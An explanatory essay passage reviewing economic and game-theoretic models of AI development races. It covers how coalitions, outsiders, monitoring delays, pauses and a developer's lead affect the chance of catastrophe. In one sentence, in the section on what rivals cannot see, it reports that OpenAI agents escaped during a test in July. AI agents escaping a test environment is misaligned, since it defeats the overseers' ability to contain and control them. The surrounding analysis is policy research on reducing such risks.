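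Almost all the numbers are assumptions. In the scenario, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute used for research doubles its pace. At full speed, with half of all compute in research, the journey takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that Gan uses as inputs.

Delay adds months of exposure, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. A year of safety research cuts all later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan defines the *value of a month* as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay, so a value of 1% means that the month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01.

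A company that is deciding whether to accept that month compares its value with what the month costs the company. If all *N* companies decided together, the cost would only be the delay in their profits, which Gan sets at *r* = 0.25% a month. A company deciding alone has two further reasons to hurry:

- A catastrophe started by any company ruins all of them, but each company counts only the harm to itself. In the model it therefore weighs only 1/*N* of the hazard that its speed adds.
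- The companies compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start improves a company's odds. In the baseline, being a year ahead of a rival multiplies the odds against that rival by 2.5.

Putting these together, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if its value is at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *κ* measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early and *π* is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With three companies, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, this hurdle is 8.3% a month. Delayed profits account for 0.25 points of it, the uncounted hazard for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Under a common rule the hurdle is 0.25%, so the companies go on slowing down long after a racing company would have stopped.

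| What drives the companies | Research share | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and uncounted hazard (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Uncounted hazard only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Neither, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule in the table maximises the companies' joint profits, and it comes close to a halt. The companies still finish in 69 months because Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling, which makes it almost 3,000 times as plentiful by the end. A year's delay is a more realistic guide to what an agreement might achieve, and it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. If every company also had to devote 25% of its compute to safety, the risk would be 4.1% under the common rule and 53.6% in a race.

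The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which of the two causes is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. Removing it second, when the companies already count all the hazard they create, closes only 39% of the gap. The average is 65%, or 44% in a milder scenario where full speed carries a 25% risk.

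Even the average probably overstates the contest's role. Gan chose the value of *κ* that makes companies put half their compute into research, instead of measuring how strongly the prize rewards speed. That value therefore also reflects whatever else makes real companies hurry, including a belief that the danger is small. In his model, if full speed carried a risk below about 12%, companies would put at least half their compute into research even without a contest. He cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. Evidence that raises companies' estimates of the danger might therefore slow them down more than the baseline suggests.

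### When only some of them slow down

Gan then holds one company to a low research share and lets the other two respond. The table also shows what the risk would be if the other two ignored the restraint and stayed at 50%. Gan does not report that column, which is calculated from his hazard figures.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if rivals did not respond | Risk with their response | Risk if all three were bound |
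|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 61% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 66–67% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 69% | 68% | 52% |

Here, the rivals slow down in response, but only slightly. When one company almost stops, the risk falls by 18 points, about 14 of which come from the hazard that company no longer creates. One company's restraint achieves 27% to 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

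The rivals slow only part of the way because they are still racing each other. With the restrained company practically out of the race, each of the other two has about an even chance of winning instead of one in three. Putting those odds into Gan's equations lowers their hurdle only from 8.3% to about 7.5% a month.

When only one company is outside the coalition, it responds very differently. Gan does not report this case, but his equations give an approximate answer. If two of the three companies cut research to 0.06% of their compute, the third cuts its own from 50% to about 4%, and the risk of catastrophe falls to about 17%. The outsider is so likely to win that extra speed hardly improves its odds, while it would lose everything in a catastrophe. But it would still finish almost three years before the coalition and take the prize about 86% of the time. If the two members instead limit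 research to 10%, the outsider keeps about 37% of its compute in research and the risk is about 60%.

Rivals may also fail to slow down at all. When a competitor eases off, a company's chance of winning rises, which has two opposite effects on its hurry:

- If its chance was below one half, the contest becomes more even, and a month's head start now shifts the odds by more. That is a reason to speed up.
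- It also has more to lose, since a catastrophe would destroy a stake that has become more valuable. That is a reason to slow down.

For small amounts of restraint among *N* equal companies, Gan finds that the second effect is stronger when Π/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2), where Π is the prize and *B* is what each surviving company is worth without it. If the ratio is smaller, rivals speed up and partly offset the restraint. The threshold is 0 for two companies, so restraint by one always leads the other to slow down somewhat. It rises to 3 for three companies, 8 for four and 15 for five. Gan models three companies and sets the prize at three times *B*, exactly at the threshold, so rivals do not respond to a small slowdown.

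His formula also covers unequal rivals. If the prize is three times *B*, an outsider speeds up in response to a small slowdown when its chance of winning is below one third, and slows down when its chance is higher. Against a coalition that acts as one company, an outsider with a one-third chance is about nine months behind. The Chinese companies in the opening example are eight months behind, so they would barely respond to a small slowdown. Even if the American lead shrank to two months, the part of their hurry that comes from the contest would fall by only about 6%.

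On these assumptions, a coalition that gives up a moderate part of its lead should expect a single outsider to continue at nearly the same speed. The model omits fear of what a rival would do if it won, and that fear could make the response stronger.

### What the White House Accord changes in this model

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord and finds that it will not slow the race. Since the accord sets no limit on speed, the hurdle for accepting a month of delay stays at 8.3%. A voluntary pledge on speed would do no better, because each signatory would gain by breaking it.

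The accord's audits could still reduce the danger by making companies put more into safety, though competition would offset part of the gain. If every company had to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing companies would put all their remaining compute into research, and the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, companies would respond to the lower danger by going faster, which would cancel roughly 26% to 34% of the improvement.

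This offset occurs among companies that have all signed the same agreement. Gan's model cannot show how well the audits would work, so the finding concerns only the incentive to hurry.

### An outsider that learns from the leader

Outsiders may also slow down without deciding to, because part of their progress comes from the leader's discoveries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes this effect in a companion model of two countries. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, the spread of the leader's methods. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month and at the start provides 81% of the follower's progress.

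If the leader halts, there is less and less left to copy. With a constant speed of own research *a*, a diffusion rate *δ* and an initial gap *G*, the follower draws level after

ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months.

In the full model, that takes 12 months, twice the original lead. The follower does not choose its speed in the model, so the result includes the effect of having less to learn but not any change in how hard the follower tries.

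A common rule that binds only the leader's companies lowers the risk much less here than in the model without a foreign rival. The research share of 0.06% that brought the risk down to 6% in that model lets the follower overtake after about 14 months in this one. If the leader's companies keep their safety share at 5% and must stay ahead, the best constant research share is 2.5%, and the risk is 57%, compared with 80% with no restraint.

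Other rules give better or worse results. The result also depends on whether the danger lasts until both countries have finished or ends when the first one does, for example because its AI can then defend against the other's.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Risk if the danger ends with the first to finish | Risk if it lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
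| Pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Limits research to 5% and raises safety to 25% | 41% | 86% |
| Limits research to 2.5%, with safety at 5% | 57% | 83% |
| Does its research with models some months old | 87% | 97% |
| Slows down whenever the monthly hazard reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

In the last two rows, restraint backfires. Without a foreign rival, the same rules lower the risk from 75% to 68% and 65%. With a rival, they slow the leader late in the race, when its systems are most dangerous, and the follower catches up, with equally capable systems but less safety knowledge. A pause at the start lets safety knowledge build up before the dangerous period, so how and when a coalition slows down can matter more than whether it does.

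If the danger ends when the first country finishes, the 12-month pause lowers the risk almost as much when the leader pauses alone (to 29%) as when both countries pause (to 27%). But pausing alone uses up the leader's whole lead, and most of the benefit disappears if the follower is still dangerous after the leader finishes. A joint pause can last longer, and at 24 months it lowers the risk to 7% under the same assumption. It lowers the risk only to 79% if the danger lasts until both countries have finished, partly because the follower's safety research is half as productive.

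Gan also asks whether two countries would keep to a joint pause. Each would gain by advancing secretly while the other waits, unless monitoring is likely enough to expose it in time for the other to respond. The pause can hold if monitoring that good costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme would need less and less time to catch up. The follower would need 12 months if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 if it started after two years. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive once that time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If both countries must also do the same verified safety research, it happens after 25.5 months instead.

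More closely matched rivals have less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. In that case, the joint pause could not begin at the baseline cost of monitoring, but it could at half that cost. Gan chose the values that the countries attach to survival and control, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not forecast how long a treaty would last.

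### Fewer competitors inside, more outside

Mergers inside the coalition and new companies outside it change the number of competitors. In the 2013 model, extra teams add risk by shrinking the leader's lead. In Gan's model, the companies start out equal, and extra ones add risk by changing what each gains from speed. Each company takes into account a smaller share of the hazard it creates, and there are more rivals it can beat to the prize with a head start.

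The table's middle columns assume that the total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of companies. The last column assumes that each new company adds its own hazard.

| Number of companies | Hurdle | Research share | Chance of catastrophe | Hurdle if each company adds its own hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% a month | 11% | 53% | 7.5% a month |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% | 8.3% |
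| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% | 8.0% |

A merger of two of the three companies would move the race from the second row to the first. Adding one outsider as capable as the others would return it to the second row, and adding two would make it worse than before the merger. As in the 2013 model, an outsider far behind would hardly matter.

The last column is an exception to the rule that more companies make each one race harder. If every company adds its own hazard, the hurdle peaks at three companies and then falls, because the prize makes up a smaller part of what they jointly stand to gain. Each company may then put less into research. Total risk still rises with the number of companies in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

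Members could also share their discoveries instead of merging. Gan shows that if every company published its findings immediately, all would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full hazard of its own research. A coalition could do this among its members, but it would have to keep the findings from outsiders, because sharing them would keep the follower close.

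Gan gives each new company its own compute, whereas *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) splits a fixed amount of industry resources among more firms. Each firm divides its share between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety. As the number of firms grows, more of the industry's resources go into speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects success to do more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' policy school, reports Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

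Where new outsiders get their resources therefore matters to a coalition. A breakaway from a member company splits the company's existing resources, and a larger share of them goes into speed. A merger has the opposite effect.

These results also complicate the case for chip controls. More resources per firm always bring the technology sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that their effect on danger reverses at the critical number of competitors. With few competitors, extra resources can make the race safer because firms spend part of them on safety. Restricting the chips of one or two remaining outsiders would therefore delay them but could also make them less careful.

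Their model gives more reason for optimism about a single firm's restraint than Gan's does. If one firm credibly commits to a slower and safer course, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. UChicago Harris adds that a cautious public project could have a similar effect on private firms. The commitment has to be credible because rivals have no reason to slow down if they expect the firm to resume racing.

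Polborn, one of the three authors, had earlier found that more competitors can make a race safer. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each player decides how few restrictions to place on its technology, and the chance of catastrophe depends only on the least restricted version. A player that is more careful than the rest loses strength without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level of restriction. How low that level can go depends only on the player that values victory most.

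Extra players reduce recklessness in this model because each has a smaller chance of winning, and a little more strength is less likely to decide the outcome. Two players are the worst case if the keenest of them values victory less than avoiding catastrophe. If the keenest player values victory more than avoiding catastrophe, three players are more reckless than two. The boundary, where the two outcomes are valued equally, comes from Polborn's condition for equilibrium.

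A coalition that merges its members until only two blocs remain could create the most dangerous number of competitors. The models disagree because catastrophe depends only on the most reckless player in Polborn's model, while every company adds to the risk in Gan's. If the main danger is one badly controlled system that no one can stop, Polborn's assumption fits better, and a new outsider is harmful mainly when it wants to win more than anyone already in the race does.

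In Polborn's model, several levels of restraint can be stable at once, including none at all. Players who move simultaneously may settle on a bad one, but if they move in sequence, they settle on the safest. A coalition that moves first can therefore lead outsiders out of a race that nobody wanted, but only as far as the outsider keenest to race is willing to go.

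## Models in which rivals watch each other and can pause

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its precautions once and cannot respond to what its rivals do. Real developers watch one another for years and can speed up, slow down or stop. If one slows down, a rival can slow down too or speed up, so the implications of a shrinking lead may depend on how the rival responds.

### A leader that lets its rival catch up

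In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their speed of AI development at any moment. Each chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A *safety threshold*, the level of capability that existing safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger unless a firm is above the threshold. If either firm is, both face a risk of catastrophe that grows with the more capable firm's distance above it. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

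Until then, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits of

exp(*αA* − *βB*), where *α* > *β* > 0.

Each developer's own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them by a smaller amount. Developers discount future profits at a rate *r*. The race has no end point and no prize for being first.

In what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing equilibrium, the firms behave as follows:

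- The firm that is behind runs at full speed until it draws level.
- The firm that is ahead runs to a distance above the threshold that it chooses, which may be no further than where it already is, and then waits.
- Firms that are level pause if they are moderately above the threshold, and once it reaches them they advance with it at speed *g*. If they are very far above it, they race on, because waiting would take too long.

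In one of their examples, *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3, and the hazard is about 6.4 times the distance above the threshold. Suppose the leader is 0.1 above the threshold and 0.1 ahead of the follower. Their formulas imply that the leader should stop at once. The follower catches up after 0.1 units of time, and both stand still for another 0.1 until the threshold reaches them. From then on, both advance at half speed and the hazard is zero.

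In a second example, with *g* = 0.9, the leader does better if it develops a little further before stopping. The threshold rises almost as fast as a firm can develop, so the extra development adds little danger, and the leader keeps its advantage for longer.

Fudenberg and Koh also explain why a leader would give up its lead. They reuse the first example, but with the leader at the threshold and 0.1 ahead of the follower. If the leader slows to half speed, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The table gives the leader's payoff per unit of its initial profits. The top figure is calculated from their formulas, and the other two are from their paper.

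| What the leader does | What the rival does once level | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down and stays slow | Slows down too | 0.370 |
| Races from the start | Races | 0.345 |
| Slows down, then races again | Races | 0.340 |

If the leader slows down, it gains about 7% if its rival joins in and loses about 1.5% if the rival doesn't. Slowing down is therefore worth trying if the leader thinks the chance of the rival joining is above 17%, provided the leader can tell as soon as the rival has caught up.

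In this equilibrium, the leader holds back so that the follower can catch up, and both hold back once they are tied. But with these numbers, a leader on the threshold that is more than about 0.29 ahead prefers to race forever, because the follower would take too long to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh add that the follower has a reason to hurry, since the leader is less willing to wait for a slow one. An outsider that keeps going at full speed after a coalition slows down may therefore be catching up in order to join the restraint. Until it catches up, its behaviour looks the same as that of an outsider that intends to keep racing.

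### When joint restraint holds

Whether firms pace or race depends mainly on the *effective hazard*. This is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual, changing hazard.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When the effective hazard is below that figure, both firms prefer racing, and no agreement to pace forever would hold.

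A leading firm that slows to speed *g* while its rival races gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α*. When the effective hazard exceeds this amount, the firm does better by slowing down for a while, so both firms racing is no longer an equilibrium.

| Effective hazard | In the first example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two figures | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
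| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | above 1 | Pacing only |

The example has an effective hazard of 0.9, so either equilibrium is possible, and the model does not predict which one the firms would reach without an agreement. An agreement could help here even without penalties, because if it led both firms to expect pacing, neither would want to abandon it. If the firms believe the hazard is low, an agreement without penalties would achieve nothing.

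Cooperating firms also don't necessarily choose the safest course. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms can earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing, if the hazard is in the middle range and profits from new capability grow fast enough.

Faster safety progress favours pacing, because firms then give up less speed by keeping up with the threshold. Suppose the hazard is 0.3 at any distance above the threshold, with *α* = 2 and *β* = 1. At *g* = 0.5 the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. At *g* = 0.9 they are 0.1 and 0.2, so the firms pace. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises with distance, fast safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because racing firms pull away from the threshold only slowly. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

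Patient firms also have more reason to pace, because the worst dangers of a race come late and impatient firms give them little weight. If the hazard is the same at every distance, danger doesn't build up over time, so the discount rate doesn't affect the boundaries.

Several assumptions make it easy for the leader to wait. The players are firms that want profits, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. A firm that lets its rival catch up loses some income, whereas a government might fear for its security. Both firms also have the same top speed. An outsider short of chips would take longer to catch up, so the coalition would have to wait longer.

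The model's most important assumptions are about safety. Nobody in the model chooses how fast the threshold rises, so a coalition cannot speed it up by spending its extra months on safety research. The threshold is also the same for both firms, and only the more capable firm creates danger, so in the model a follower can run at full speed behind a careful leader without putting anyone at risk. In practice, if the outsider has weaker safety methods than the coalition, it could cause a catastrophe while trying to catch up.

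### What rivals cannot see

Joint restraint also depends on how soon each side would notice that the other had broken it. Developers often have models in-house that are more capable than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore examine a version in which a model stays hidden until its developer deploys it, after a delay *L*. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can react.

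Each firm paces as long as the other appears to do the same, and races forever once it sees a breach. That threat works only if the delay is short enough. The table applies the paper's formula to a hazard that is constant above the threshold, again with *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *r* = 3.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
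| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any delay |

The unit of time has no fixed length, so only ratios between times are meaningful. When the hazard rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the firms can tolerate a delay seven times as long. Secrecy is most damaging when the hazard is barely high enough to make restraint worthwhile.

Firms can shorten the delay by letting others see their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators who work inside the companies, such as those from METR, which tests frontier models. Amodei's first step, giving outside evaluators employee-like access, would do this for the coalition. Unless the outsider also accepted evaluators, its models would remain hidden, and the coalition would have to judge from public releases whether it was pacing.

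This version of the model also assumes that hidden AI systems are harmless until their developer deploys them. OpenAI agents escaped during a test in July, so secret development is probably more dangerous than the model assumes.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) earlier studied firms that can stop but not start again. Two firms advance at the same speed, and the hazard disappears once both have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where more progress would not be worth the risk even to a firm whose rival stood still. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and stop too.

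If news of a stop takes time to reach the rival, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. In one example, the hazard is 1, so a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. Two firms that are sure the other will act sensibly could therefore avoid an endless race even with very slow monitoring.

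Doubt about the rival makes stopping much harder. Fudenberg and Koh next let each firm suspect that the other is of a type that never stops, whatever happens. With the same numbers, if a firm sees less than about a 5% chance that its rival is rational, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, however good the monitoring. At about 8%, the outcome depends on the average delay in a surprising way:

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What can happen |
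|---|---|
| 2.3 to 4 | Both may stop on an agreed date, or both may race forever |
| 0.56 to 2.3 | Rational firms always race |
| Below 0.56 | Rational firms no longer race for certain, and the more they trust each other, the less likely both are to race forever |

The sooner a firm can learn that its rival has stopped, the less it loses by racing until it has proof. If both firms wait for proof, neither stops. Stopping first and relying on the other to follow becomes worthwhile only when news arrives faster still. Better monitoring can therefore break an agreement to pause on the same day, unless the improvement is large. The example is extreme, since disaster is so close that even an 8% chance that the rival is rational can justify stopping, but the incentive to wait for proof would exist with other numbers too.

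A close race also makes secrecy more dangerous. Joint restraint between equals may be easier to start, but it is harder to police. In the agreement model that Gan calibrated, deterring a secret advance takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring when the follower has as much compute as the leader, because the follower would catch up sooner.

### A moratorium between two states

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or to race with a 15% risk. The model therefore has no monitoring, but its treatment of the lead helps separate the effects of repetition from those of the payoffs.

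If both states do the same thing, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/*σ*)),

where Δ is its lead and *σ* measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(0.15/*σ*), which is about 4.5 when *σ* = 0.1. If the leader pauses, the follower does too as long as the cost of a disaster, *C*, is at least

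*W*(1 − exp(−0.15/*σ*))*P*/0.15 − 1.

As before, a safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, so *W* is the winner's advantage. When the leader is far ahead, the follower will probably lose unless it gambles, so it needs a stronger reason to pause.

The formulas give these minimum costs for *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1:

| Lead | For the follower to pause if the leader does | For the leader to pause if the follower does | For the leader to pause even if the follower races |
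|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| None | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 |

As the lead shrinks from 0.2 to zero, the cost at which a joint pause becomes stable falls from 3.6 to 1.6. But the cost below which a joint race is stable, shown in the last column, rises from 1.4 to 8.9. A narrow lead therefore makes both outcomes possible over a wider range of beliefs about the danger.

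The risk a coalition takes by giving up its lead depends on how bad the two sides think a disaster would be. At *C* = 2, as in the earlier example, giving up a lead of 0.2 makes a joint pause possible. At *C* = 4, a leader that is 0.2 ahead pauses whatever it expects the follower to do, and the follower foresees this and pauses too. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Safe Harmony". If the two sides are tied at *C* = 4, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause, a situation they call "Trust". So when both sides fear disaster this much, a leader that gives up its lead makes the pause depend on mutual trust, when it would otherwise have paused out of self-interest.

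Two other changes make a pause easier. At a tie, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the required cost from 1.6 to about 0.8, and so does doubling the uncertainty *σ* to 0.2. A state that is unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence gains less from a sprint.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states are moving towards the conditions for a moratorium because the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They point to open letters by researchers, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. This shows that concern has spread, but it is weak evidence about *C*, the cost of a disaster relative to the value of victory. A government can found a safety institute and still consider second place nearly as bad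 as a disaster. Most of the polling is also American, although the follower in the case people worry about most is China.

### A race to deploy first

The finance researcher Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much darker conclusion. Two equal players can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI) at any time, and the first to do so takes the whole prize *V*. Waiting gives them time for safety research and so raises the probability *π* that the AI is aligned. Deployment costs *I*, and a misaligned AI costs each player *D*, whoever deployed it. The payoffs are

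first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

second: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

A player deploys as soon as being first is better than being second. The disaster term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the condition becomes *V* > *I*/*π*. A worse disaster therefore does not delay deployment, which Tan calls the cancellation effect.

Suppose *π* = 0.8, *I* = 10 and *D* = 100. The players deploy once the prize reaches 12.5. Deploying is worth the risk for the player who does it only if the prize is at least 37.5, and for both players together only if it is at least 62.5. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 37.5 the "suicide region". If *D* doubles to 200, the players still deploy at 12.5, although the prize must now be at least 62.5 for deploying to be worth the risk for the player who does it.

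The equations suggest two remedies. One is a liability that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe system, which does not cancel out of the equations. To delay deployment until deploying was worthwhile for both players, the liability would have to equal 2*D*, or 200 in the example. Tan proposes that developers post money in advance and lose it if they deploy without independent certification, but he admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. The other remedy is to give the second player 40% of the prize, which would have the same effect in the example.

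The cost of a disaster cancels out in Tan's model because Tan assumes that if one player waits, the rival deploys an equally dangerous AI at the same moment, so waiting protects nobody. In the 2013 model, a follower can overtake only by taking more risk than the leader, so the cost of a disaster restrains it. That cost also restrains firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models, because a firm that stops can lead the other to stop. Tan's assumption also underlies the prediction that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. That prediction applies best to a race in which neither side believes the other can be persuaded to wait.

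When a player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, the disaster term returns and speeds up the race. The player gains an extra *D*(*π*(self) − *π*(rival)) from deploying first. If it puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and the rival's at 0.7, this gain is 10 in the example, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. A coalition that considers itself more careful than the outsider has the same incentive, which grows with how bad it thinks a disaster would be.

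Tan's formulas contain no lead because the players are equal. He considers a lead only when he discusses verification, and he argues this part in words without deriving it. If monitoring shows that the rival cannot deploy for a long time, the leader can wait until deployment is worth the risk, but the time it can safely wait gets shorter as its lead shrinks. Near the end of the race, monitoring can also show the follower that it is about to lose, and the follower may then deploy an unfinished system. Tan therefore wants governments to combine verification with an agreement to share the prize.

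### Waiting to learn

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the follower may become more careful once it catches up. In the paper's model, two states move up through three levels of knowledge by chance. In each period, a state can deploy the most capable version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a less capable version that it understands better, or wait. At the top level, deployment is safe. If there is a disaster, each state's payoff falls by 1. If a state loses without a disaster, its payoff falls by its enmity, *e*.

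In one illustration, each deployment of a developer's most capable version carries an 11% risk of disaster, and deploying a version one level lower carries a 1% risk. A follower at the first level has only the 11% option. Once it reaches the second level, it can deploy a first-level version at a risk of 1%.

Catching up therefore reduces the danger if the follower would otherwise have gambled. Suppose the follower expects to lose unless it acts, and let *q* be the chance that its attempt ends the race, through victory or disaster. It is better off gambling if *eq* is greater than 0.11, where *e* is enmity, so at an enmity of 0.9, *q* has to be above about 12%. A less hostile or less capable follower waits while it is behind, but when it draws level, both states start deploying the 1% version and the danger rises. If *eq* is 0.02 or less, neither state takes any risk.

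A three-state version of the model more closely resembles a coalition with one outsider. In this version, at intermediate levels of enmity and capability, two equal leaders and one follower can be safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader with two followers.

Shared safety research can also increase the total danger in this model. With an enmity of 0.3, for example, the states always deploy their most capable version if its risk is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the follower holds back. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and both choose the safer version if they draw level. Research that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would make each deployment safer, but the states would deploy far more recklessly, so the total danger could rise. At higher enmity, the risk has to be greater before they hold back at all, so safety research is more likely to help.

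This assumes that a follower that gains capability also gains the understanding needed to use it safely. That is plausible if the follower catches up through its own research. But an outsider that copies the leader's methods or steals its models could gain the capability without the understanding, and would then have no safer version to fall back on.

The gap between leader and follower also matters when the leader offers something in return for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When technological supremacy is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only if the gap is intermediate. If this result holds, a coalition could lose its chance of a bargain by letting its lead become too small.

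### Why the models disagree about a narrow lead

In the 2013 model, safety equals the lead divided by the follower's enmity. The lead protects the leader against a single gamble that would end the race.

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the leader gives up its lead to reach a point where both firms can slow down. Overtaking brings extra profits but doesn't end the race, and the other firm can respond by racing too. Each firm therefore weighs a temporary gain against a long future of shared, safe profits. The smaller the lead, the less the leader has to give up before both can slow down.

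Roussel and colleagues also find that a tie can make a joint pause possible, even though each state in their model chooses only once, so repetition isn't the only cause of the disagreement. In the 2013 model, even the smallest cut in precautions wins a tied race, so tied teams undercut each other until no safety is left. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state must either pause completely or accept a 15% risk of disaster, and it may lose even if it takes that risk, so cheating is a bigger step with a less certain reward than in the 2013 model.

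How well the threat to race later deters cheating therefore depends largely on whether AI development has a decisive last step. If both sides believe that the next model will give its owner a decisive advantage, the threat fails because racing later would be too late. If they know in advance which step is the last, each should expect the other to break the agreement then, and so has less reason to keep it in the meantime. Tan's model describes that final stage. The threat still works if progress brings a series of advantages that rivals can match, or if nobody knows which step will be decisive. The same narrow lead could therefore be a good basis for joint restraint several years before the decisive step and very dangerous in the last few months.

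How the outsider closes the gap also matters. In the 2013 model it catches up by dropping precautions, while in *Safety Not Guaranteed* the follower catches up by learning and has safer options by then. A coalition that measures the gap only in months cannot tell these cases apart, so it also needs to know how careful the outsider is.

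## The lead as time kept for a later pause

Many opponents of an early slowdown do not rely on a model of how rivals respond. They see the lead as a reserve of time that a coalition should keep until its systems become dangerous. The argument has four premises:

1. As systems approach the dangerous level, making them safe will take extra months of work, some of which researchers can do only on those systems.
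2. Only a developer that is ahead can take those months without a less careful rival getting there first.
3. A month of safety work near the dangerous level achieves more than a month of it now.
4. A month of lead spent now will be missing later.

If all four are true, a coalition that slows down early trades its most valuable months for less valuable ones.

Suppose a developer has a working system but needs another six months to build and test a reliable way to control it. If a rival is two months behind, stopping to do that work means losing the lead, and perhaps any influence over what happens next. The more rivals are close behind, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without safeguards.

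A lead also lets a developer use safeguards that make its AI less effective. If people have to approve every important step, for example, a system might do research at a tenth of its normal speed. A developer far enough ahead can accept that slowdown for a while and use the time to reach an agreement with its rivals or find safeguards that slow its AI less.

On this reasoning, the United States should not pause alone in the hope that an international agreement will follow. If none does, its lead over China will be smaller when time matters most. A government with a rival close behind also needs much stronger evidence of danger before it restrains its own companies.

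But an American pause would not necessarily leave the two countries even. China might slow down too, or the pause might last so long that China gained a large lead that gave it time to be careful. Most people who worry about the American lead would consider a Chinese lead a defeat.

### Anthropic's version of the argument

In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei described how a country might use its lead. He agreed that China would jump ahead if the US simply slowed down, so he proposed creating a margin with export controls. If the US were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps use six months of that lead to make its own systems safe. He added that the attempt might be futile.

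In its policy paper *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic argues that the US and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped chip smuggling, closed off Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres and prevented Chinese companies from copying American models. China would then not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic calls this lead "breathing room" and wants democracies to use it to set rules and norms for AI, but the paper's three recommendations do not include a pause.

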